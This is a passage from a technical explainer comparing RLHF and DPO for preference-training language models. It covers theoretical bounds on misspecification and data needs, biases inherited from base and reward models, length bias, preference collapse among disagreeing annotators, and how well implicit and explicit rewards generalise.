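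Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. They did not compare either method with RLHF or measure how much of the true reward the policy could not express, so AuxDPO may help for some other reason.

### Why the policy has the harder target

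Language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs, so some misspecification is almost certain. The choice of method depends on whether this affects the policy or the reward model more. Shi and colleagues think a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to learn a more complicated function.

Besides anticipating future reward at every token, the policy has to account for the reference model. Let $q(s,a)$ be the target for token $a$ after the text $s$. For the final token, $q$ is the reward of the finished output. For any earlier token,

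$$q(s,a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s,a)}\exp\big(q(sa,a')/\beta\big),$$

where $sa$ is the text with $a$ added. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for $a$ by $\exp(q/\beta)$ and rescales.

In the earlier example of answers about cats and dogs, the reference model gave all four answers the same probability, and the ideal policy opened with "Cats" 61% of the time. Now suppose the reference model gives the worse ending a 90% probability after "Cats". The ideal policy then opens with "Cats" only 38% of the time, because producing a good answer about cats now incurs a larger KL penalty. The rewards have not changed, so a reward model would have nothing new to learn.

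This helps explain why developers can sometimes manage with a small reward model but not with a small policy. It also makes a weak policy with an adequate reward model, the case that favours RLHF, seem more likely than the reverse. But this is an intuition about difficulty, because the formula does not show that a particular network will represent the reward well and the ideal policy badly.

### How many comparisons each method needs

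Even if both networks are adequate, a harder target can require more data. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task with outputs of two tokens. Each token is described by $d$ features, but the true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them, so an ideal reward model needs only $k$ non-zero weights for that token. The ideal policy must also account for how the first token affects the value of the second. The researchers designed the features so that this effect depends on all $d$ of them, which makes the policy's weights dense.

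Error here is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward differences over the $n$ pairs in the dataset. The figures below leave out constants and use $d=1{,}000$, $k=50$ and $n=100{,}000$.

| Method | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, searching for the best $k$ features | $k\log d/n$ | 0.0035 |
| Reward model, efficient approximation | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.059 |
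| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.01 |

With the search for the best features, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that an effective reward model can rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, so a sparsity of 5% is plausible.

The result is hard to use in practice because the search would have to consider about $10^{85}$ sets of 50 features. The efficient approximation penalises large weights instead, but its guarantee is worse than DPO's in the example. It may do better than its guarantee, though the theorem does not show that it would beat DPO.

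The example's sample size is also too small for the theorem to apply. DPO is certain to have an error of order $d/n$ only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2\log d$, or about 7 million pairs here. With 10 million pairs, the errors would be about 0.000035 for the exhaustive search and 0.0001 for DPO. Even then, the bounds on the finished policies overlap, because RLHF's policy would fall short of the ideal by at most about 0.19 and DPO's by at least about 0.10 in the worst case, again ignoring constants.

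Ordinary reward-model training does not explicitly enforce sparsity either. A reward model that fitted all $d$ weights without constraint would also have an error of order $d/n$. RLHF has an advantage only if something in its training favours simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues suggest that neural networks may have this tendency, but the theorem does not cover it.

Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, and found that an explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward when pairs were scarce. This result fits the theory better than Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, in which the gap between the final policies stayed roughly constant as the data shrank.

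### Earlier bounds with different assumptions

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared how much data the methods need. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the logarithm of the policy's probability is a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, up to a constant for each prompt. If the true reward and the ideal policy both fit these forms, the errors caused by limited data are of order

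$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

With 1,000 features each for the reward and the policy, and 100,000 preference pairs, RLHF's error is about 0.1. DPO's is 0.01 if $\beta$ is 1, 0.1 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and 0.2 if $\beta$ is 0.05. A larger $\beta$ reduces this error but also holds the policy closer to the reference model. Nika and colleagues count that closeness as a loss because they judge policies by their true reward without subtracting the KL penalty. Balancing the two effects gives a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and DPO's error is then of the same order. At that $\beta$, RLHF has the advantage if the reward needs fewer features than the policy, which Nika and colleagues think is more likely in tasks with many steps.

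They also suggest that RLHF does better when there are fewer pairs than features, as is usual for large language models. The formulas are of little use in that case, because RLHF's bound is then greater than 1. Rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1 anyway.

Shi and colleagues change several of these assumptions. They subtract the KL penalty when judging a policy, because both methods were designed to optimise the penalised objective. They give the reward model and the policy the same number of features, so an advantage for RLHF cannot come from a smaller reward model. Their policy also generates one token at a time, so each choice must account for future reward, whereas most of Nika and colleagues' analysis treats the whole output as a single choice. Shi and colleagues note that when the output is a single choice and the reward model and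 policy use the same features, both methods estimate the same weights and need the same amount of data. This makes it hard to conclude much from the different forms of Nika and colleagues' two formulas when $d_R$ and $d_P$ are equal.

The two analyses agree about the case where the reward model cannot represent the true reward. Nika and colleagues find that RLHF has an additional error in this case that more data cannot remove. DPO can reduce its own additional error by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows, provided that the policy network can represent the ideal policy.

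## Does dropping the reward model remove bias?

The theory above assumes that preference labels accurately reflect what people want. Real annotators may favour long answers or repeat stereotypes, and both RLHF and DPO can learn these habits from the labels. However, if the reward model is a major source of bias, a DPO policy should be less biased than an RLHF policy trained on the same pairs. Whether it is less biased in practice depends on how much bias comes from other sources.

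| Source of bias | RLHF | Offline DPO on human-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Reaches the policy through the reward model | Reaches the policy directly |
| Pretrained model | Shapes the policy, the reference model and usually the reward model | Shapes the policy and the reference model |
| Fitting the reward | The explicit reward model may learn shortcuts | The implicit reward may learn shortcuts |
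| Optimisation | The KL penalty preserves the reference model's habits, and the policy can exploit the scorer | The ideal policy is the same, and the loss is also sensitive to length |
| Judge used for evaluation | Can hide or exaggerate a bias | Can hide or exaggerate a bias |

DPO completely removes only one source of bias, the separate reward model. Without that model, the policy cannot pick up its inherited leanings or fitting errors. If a reward model labels the preference pairs, however, the policy can still pick them up through the labels.

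### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it may inherit that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in ten leading open reward models, six built from Meta's Llama and four from Google's Gemma.

Each reward model scored one-word answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst. The answers came from word lists that psychologists compiled and validated. One list contains "agency" words about individual goals (freedom, success, ability) and "communion" words about relationships (love, family, friendship).

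On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, so the rankings depended on the question as well as the words. The averages differed by about two-fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which statisticians usually call a small to medium effect and Christian and colleagues call medium.

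These preferences are relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The results were less clear for a second word list, which covered five moral themes. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction on the negative prompts, so they may reflect a preference for the words themselves more than a value.

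The ten models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped closing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together.

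A reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B was an exception. It favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and training on the 77,000 pairs did not narrow its gap with the Llama model, which remained after 106,000 pairs. Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the group's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

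The experiment tested only one-word answers, and the retrained models were small, but it supports part of the case against reward models. Two developers with the same preference data can end up with reward models that give higher scores to different values, and neither would find the cause by inspecting the labels.

### The same leanings in the starting policy

Christian and colleagues then traced the difference to the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to agency and communion words, and found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

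They also borrowed the idea behind DPO that any language model can be treated as a tuned version of another, with the log-ratio of their probabilities as its implicit reward. To ignore words that neither model would write, they weighted each log-ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

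A policy trained with DPO starts from these probabilities. Christian and colleagues trained no policies, so the consequences for DPO are inferred here from the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies the reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model writes "Freedom" three times as often as "Love", and people like the two answers equally. With plenty of accurate labels, DPO leaves the ratio at three to one, because equally liked answers have the same reward and so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor.

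RLHF with an accurate reward model would do the same. If the reward model came from the same family and overrated "Freedom" by 0.1, then with $\beta=0.1$ the ratio would rise to about eight to one. If it underrated "Freedom" by 0.1, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 to one. A biased reward model can therefore add to the starting model's bias or partly cancel it. DPO avoids the reward model's error but keeps the starting model's bias.

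Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, come closest to testing this directly. They trained eight policies, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), two datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogue data) and two methods (DPO and PPO). Each policy then read short stories in which, for example, someone has baked a bad cake and asks a friend how it tasted. It chose what the friend would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing".

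The researchers used a mathematical model of human politeness, developed by psychologists, to estimate from these choices how much weight each policy gave to being informative, being kind and being seen to strike a particular balance between the two. These weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training, and the starting model had a more persistent effect on them than the dataset or the choice between DPO and PPO.

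This is evidence against the idea that dropping the reward model changes a policy's values much. But it is not a clean test, because PPO used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, instead of one fitted to the same pairs. ArmoRM is also one of the Llama-based models in Christian and colleagues' sample, so the Qwen policies trained with PPO were scored by a model from another family.

### Harms that grow during DPO

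A policy's inherited bias can change during training. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) examined how 16 Llama and Pythia models wrote about transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people. They gave the models 90,000 openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", with some about men and women for comparison. A classifier then marked whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively.

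The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the continuations were negative for gender-diverse people than for men and women. Some DPO policies started from the pretrained model, which also served as the reference model, and others started from a fine-tuned version.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | DPO from pretrained | DPO from fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
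| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The result of DPO depended heavily on the reference model. DPO from the pretrained model reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. DPO from the fine-tuned model left a larger gap than the pretrained model had in three of the four models. In Llama 13B, most of that increase happened during fine-tuning, while in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, DPO itself added about three points.

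The training data may explain some of this. It came from three preference datasets, one of which draws on Reddit and includes arguments about transgender athletes. Ovalle and colleagues also found insults and sexual material in examples meant to demonstrate refusals. They suggest that fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone may teach a model to reproduce such material, because this training leaves out the rejected answers that would provide contrast. They did not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the models' existing biases.

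They also measured bias in the implicit reward. They took 15,600 stigmatising sentences, such as a claim that transgender people are unfit for professional work, and paired each with the same sentence about a group such as cisgender people. An unbiased implicit reward would favour each version half the time. Seven of the eight DPO policies favoured the sentence about gender-diverse people significantly more than half the time, and the rate reached 92% in the Llama 13B policy trained from a fine-tuned model.

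The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so a bias that DPO left unchanged would cancel out. These rates suggest that preference training made the stigmatising sentences relatively more likely. The reference model's bias was only weakly related to which sentence had the higher implicit reward, with correlations between −0.37 and 0.21.

DPO can amplify a social bias without a reward model. Ovalle and colleagues did not test RLHF, so it is unknown whether it would have done better or worse.

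An attempt to reduce bias can have side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. One describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which teacher is good. If the text gives no evidence about either, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions include evidence, and the model should then pick one of the teachers.

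Training used only questions about gender, but average accuracy also rose on all the other attributes, including age, religion and race. However, on questions without enough evidence, all three models became significantly worse where the stereotype concerned physical appearance, and Llama 3.1 8B also became worse on sexual orientation and disability.

One possible reason is that the models were too cautious at first, and often refused to pick a person even when the text supported an answer. Training may have made them readier to choose, which improves their answers when the text contains evidence but makes them worse when it doesn't. Some of the improvement was in format, since Mistral 7B became much better at replying with a single letter as instructed. Paraschou and colleagues tested only DPO, so they cannot show whether training with a reward model would have distributed the effects differently.

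### Longer answers without a reward model

Length is the best-studied bias in preference training. RLHF policies tend to write much longer answers than their starting models, and researchers had usually blamed the reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO had the same problem. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on the Reddit summaries.

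Annotators had only slightly favoured longer outputs. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but the DPO policy's answers were about twice as long as either. Lower values of $\beta$ led to longer answers.

The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the policy had written. Explicit reward models have been criticised for much the same dependence on length.

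*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the DPO loss itself adds to length bias. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum of per-token log-ratios. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises every token's log-ratio by 0.01, the implicit reward rises by 0.3 for a 300-token winner and by 0.1 for a 100-token loser. The loss falls, although the policy has learned nothing about quality. If the winner is the shorter answer, the same change makes the loss rise.

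To test this, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on each. Training on the set with longer preferred responses raised its average score on five benchmarks from 49.7 to 51.0. Training on the other set lowered the average to 40.6, and the model's score for following instructions dropped from 37 to 6.

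Their remedy, SamPO, randomly drops tokens from the longer answer when computing the loss, so that both sums have the same number of terms. With SamPO, the model trained on shorter winners scored 49.7, the same as before training. Most of the collapse therefore came from how the loss treats length rather than from poor answers in the data.

Lu and colleagues regard this dependence on length as a flaw specific to DPO, because an explicit reward model gives the whole answer a single score. But explicit reward models can also learn length bias from the labels. Both groups' experiments show that removing the reward model does not eliminate length bias, but they don't show which method lengthens answers more, because neither group trained an RLHF policy on the same preference pairs.

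### Pairs labelled by a biased scorer

A reward model that labels the pairs for DPO can pass on its biases. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give an example of such a bias, in which a reward model scored a well-formatted but false explanation of autumn leaves slightly above a plain and correct one.

Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on those pairs with DPO. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B's answers to a set of test questions changed after DPO.

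| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Length | Bold markers | Paragraph breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | +16% | +43% | +11% |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | +22% | +26% | +1% |
| INF (70 billion) | +26% | +33% | +3% |

The labels do not fully explain the longer answers. FsfairX preferred the longer answer in 63% of pairs and INF in only 51%, yet the policy trained on INF's labels wrote the longest answers. When INF did prefer the longer answer, it may have been longer by a wider margin. The result also fits the argument that DPO can lengthen answers even when the labels hardly favour length.

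### Judges with the same tastes

The judge that compares finished policies can share these biases. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's verdicts on 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the models' answers. A method that makes answers longer can therefore seem to improve them.

This may explain why DPO's win rate on the dialogue data peaks very early and then stops improving. In Park and colleagues' run, the peak came within the first tenth of a pass through the data, by which time the answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. When the researchers penalised length, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. They suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias towards longer answers and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

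However, GPT-4 does not always favour longer answers. On the same dialogue data, Lu and colleagues found that a SimPO policy won 79% of comparisons with the starting model, although its answers averaged only 15 tokens. In one example, the dataset's preferred answer offered to send some links, while the SimPO policy replied only "Sure!". Reporting average length beside the win rate would expose both problems.

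### When annotators disagree

A preference dataset can also be unfair to a minority even when every label is honest. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in two projects with trained annotators. People may disagree because of their culture or experience, and the right answer may depend on who is asking.

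RLHF and DPO both average over disagreement among annotators. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a reward difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if every annotator were unsure and chose A 70% of the time. Neither loss depends on who gave each label, so both treat a consistent minority like random noise. IPO's win rates also average over annotators.

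How often the ideal policy writes A depends on $\beta$ and the reference model. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the policy writes A 70% of the time, matching the annotators. At $\beta=0.1$ it writes A 99.98% of the time. Even a 51–49 split among annotators becomes 60–40 at $\beta=0.1$ and 69–31 at $\beta=0.05$. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority's preference, "preference collapse". With no KL penalty, the policy writes only the highest-scoring answer, however narrow the majority.

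The KL penalty prevents total collapse but adds its own bias. If $\beta$ stays at 1, where the policy should match the 70–30 split, but the reference model already generates A 90% of the time, the optimal policy generates A 95% of the time. If the reference model instead generates A only 10% of the time, the optimal policy generates it 21% of the time, although most people prefer it. These distortions occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better reward modelling cannot fix them.

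Xiao and colleagues analysed RLHF, but DPO has the same ideal policy when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the same percentages should apply to DPO with enough data. If each pair has only one label, DPO may overshoot them, as in the earlier example.

Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

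The best policy for this objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, which reproduces the 70–30 split exactly. The usual objective would give the same policy if $\beta=1$ and the reference model assigned every output equal probability. Since most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, Xiao and colleagues apply the method only to outputs that resemble natural language. In PPO experiments, the method reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model.

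Matching the annotators is not always desirable. A restaurant chain that asks which dish to add to its menu would want to know that 30% of its customers prefer the vegan one. But if 30% of annotators missed an arithmetic mistake, the policy should not make that mistake 30% of the time. A developer cannot tell from the preference data alone whether annotators disagreed because their tastes differ or because some of them made errors.

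### Repairing the scorer, the pairs or the loss

Developers can correct bias in a separate reward model before they train the policy. The simplest method subtracts a penalty for length from each score. Another uses a form of regression to estimate how much of the score depends on length, then removes that part. Shinoda and colleagues identify neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks any of five superficial features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and set those neurons to their median values. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX.

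They used each repaired version of GRM to label pairs for DPO on Llama 3 8B and compared the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2.0. The first column of results shows the win rate adjusted for length.

| Scorer | Adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no DPO | 26.1 | 32.1 | 1,968 |
| Original GRM | 37.5 | 47.5 | 2,193 |
| Length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 1,571 |
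| Regression | 39.8 | 47.6 | 2,119 |
| Fixed neurons | 41.9 | 50.1 | 2,201 |

The length penalty produced the best adjusted win rate, but it made the policy's answers much shorter than those of the starting policy, and the unadjusted win rate fell. Fixing the neurons improved both win rates without this shortening. On Gemma 2 9B, the fix removed only about an eighth of the extra length that GRM's labels had caused, and with FsfairX it made almost no difference to length. The win rates came from an AI judge, so some of the gain could reflect the judge's own biases.

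Repairing a scorer does nothing for pairs that people have already labelled. Developers can change the loss instead, as Park and colleagues do by adding a length term to DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha=0.01$, a winner that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the gap, which lowers the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.27. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. At similar answer lengths, this raised win rates over ordinary DPO by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

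The correction needs tuning. When Lu and colleagues tried it on the dialogue data, answers averaged 246 tokens, against 250 for ordinary DPO. SamPO reduced the average to 113 and raised the win rate from 74% to 83%. On the Reddit summaries, however, SamPO won more comparisons than DPO but wrote longer summaries (70 tokens against 54). With a 72-billion-parameter model, human annotators judged 78% of SamPO's answers acceptable, compared with 72% of DPO's.

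Changing the loss works well for length bias because length is easy to count. Stereotypes have no such simple measure, so developers have mostly had to reduce social bias by changing the preference pairs. More data reduced the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, but did not help with Qwen. In Paraschou and colleagues' experiment, pairs aimed at one bias made another worse. Because this can happen, developers need to test attributes they did not target and keep ambiguous questions separate from clear ones. Ovalle and colleagues recommend building such tests with the communities concerned, because the standard benchmarks they reviewed rarely covered gender-diverse people.

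A separate scorer makes some of this testing easier, because developers can test it before they train a policy, and one repair applies to every pair it labels. Developers can also check DPO's implicit reward, but only once training has begun to change the policy. Neither check addresses bias that the policy already has from pretraining. For that, Christian and colleagues point to the choice of base model and the filtering of its pretraining data, which both come before developers choose between RLHF and DPO.

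## How well each kind of reward judges unfamiliar outputs

Reward models may score unfamiliar outputs badly, an objection that DPO's advocates raise. DPO also produces a scorer, the implicit reward, and it may generalise no better. Researchers can compare the two without training an RLHF policy. They train both kinds of scorer from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They then measure each scorer's ranking accuracy, which is the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

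The implicit reward is not needed to score outputs once offline DPO has finished, but its mistakes still matter because it measures how training changed the policy. If it ranks an unseen pair wrongly, training has raised the worse output's probability relative to the better one's.

### A small gap on new datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of scorer from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on each of three datasets: UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations and Anthropic's dialogue data. They then tested each scorer on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and training data.

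| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| From five other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

On familiar data, the explicit and implicit rewards were equally good, and the explicit reward won 52% of the individual comparisons. Lin and colleagues found that it won 95% on unfamiliar datasets.

Two more experiments each changed only one thing. In one, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but versions of Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. In the other, the scorers were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both. Across all five settings, its accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

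Rafailov and colleagues had made the same switch from Reddit to news and found that DPO's policy outperformed PPO's. Lin and colleagues' result makes it harder to attribute PPO's worse performance to explicit rewards generalising less well than implicit ones.

The implicit reward was more accurate on some tests. With Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena, it was correct on 73.6% of RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 62.0% for the explicit reward. Training on UltraFeedback instead made the explicit reward more accurate on the same questions, at 83.0% compared with 71.7%.

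Some of the gap may come from the training settings. Lin and colleagues trained the explicit reward for one pass through the data, and the implicit reward for two passes at a lower learning rate. They chose both settings for their accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which may not best predict accuracy on other data.

### Whether a judge has to learn to write

Swamy and colleagues explain results like these by arguing that judging is easier to learn than writing. An explicit reward model only has to judge, whereas the network behind an implicit reward is also the policy, so it seems to need both skills. However, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this network can learn to judge outputs without learning to write good ones.

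Their proof relies on an implicit reward measuring how much a probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose the reference model writes a correct solution once in a billion attempts, and β is 0.1. If the policy makes every correct solution about 2.7 times as likely relative to every incorrect one, its implicit reward will rank all such pairs correctly, with a margin of 0.1. The policy would still solve the problem less than three times in a billion attempts.

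Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is hard in general. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit reward 0.980. The implicit reward's policy failed to generate a valid route for any of the networks, including those it had trained on.

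The experiment shows that an implicit reward can learn to judge outputs without first learning to generate them. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether the difficulty of generating outputs explains why RLHF policies beat DPO policies. The task may also suit an implicit reward unusually well. A route is valid if each step follows an existing connection, so a score that adds up one token at a time can check it step by step. Few judgements about the quality of a chat answer can be divided into such separate checks.

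### Why the exact words matter

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular tokens in an answer. They worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other answer. To simplify the algebra, they assumed that training doesn't change the network's hidden representations, which are the vectors $h$ that the network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors.

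For an explicit reward, the score of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\;h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the weight on the pair, which is larger when the scorer ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote an inner product, a measure of similarity. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's, even if the new answer shares no words with the winner.

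The formula for the implicit reward is longer, but it becomes simple when all the answers are single tokens and the prompt stays the same:

$$\Delta\hat r(x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\,\|h(x)\|^2\,\big(\mathbf 1[\bar y=y_w]-\mathbf 1[\bar y=y_l]-\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The formula does not measure whether two different tokens mean the same thing. Suppose a policy learns that "yes" beats "no" as a reply to some statement. The last column gives the value of the final bracket.

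| Reply | Starting probability | Change in implicit reward (relative units) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.2 |

"Certainly" loses score although it means the same as the winner, "yes", because probabilities sum to one and raising one lowers others. It loses exactly as much as "nope", so training does not help the scorer distinguish the better of the two. An explicit reward would rank them correctly if the network represented "certainly" as similar to "yes" and "nope" as similar to "no".

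Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the representations stay fixed and every training answer is one token long, an implicit reward does no better than chance on pairs of tokens that were not training answers, however long training lasts. With longer answers, the change in a new answer's reward depends on how each of its tokens relates to every token in the training answers. A matching token in a similar context raises the reward, but a different token that could have gone in the same place can lower it, so a good paraphrase of the preferred answer can lose reward.

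To see whether this also happens when training changes the whole network, the researchers trained scorers from four small language models to prefer agreement with a statement. The winning answers were phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the losing ones were phrases such as "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward's accuracy was about 0.02.

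That is far worse than guessing, and the choice of phrases probably contributed. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response would be", and two of the four losing answers in training begin with "My". A scorer that had learned to give lower scores to answers starting with "My" would rank the paraphrases in the wrong order. The theory describes this kind of dependence on tokens, but paraphrases of ordinary answers would rarely overlap with the losing answers in such a misleading way.

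### Rewording compared with a change of subject

Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of scorers on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they gave both kinds of scorer the same learning rate and number of training passes, and checked that both fitted the training pairs about equally well. For the reworded tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat answers or translated them into French and Spanish.

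| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same pairs in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
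| Maths | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Maths | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit reward was more accurate on all the reworded chat pairs. It was far more accurate, too, when both scorers were trained on one maths dataset and tested on another, which Razin and colleagues also treat as a change of wording. When the subject changed, the implicit reward usually did as well or better. Averaged over the three maths and code tests, the chat-trained implicit reward was 72.0% accurate, compared with 62.1% for the explicit one.

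The theory predicts the results for reworded outputs. For outputs on a new subject, it predicts only that the explicit reward should have no particular advantage. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward sometimes does better there. On the RewardBench maths questions, the implicit reward scored 73.7% after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on maths, so its success was probably due to something other than recognising correct reasoning.

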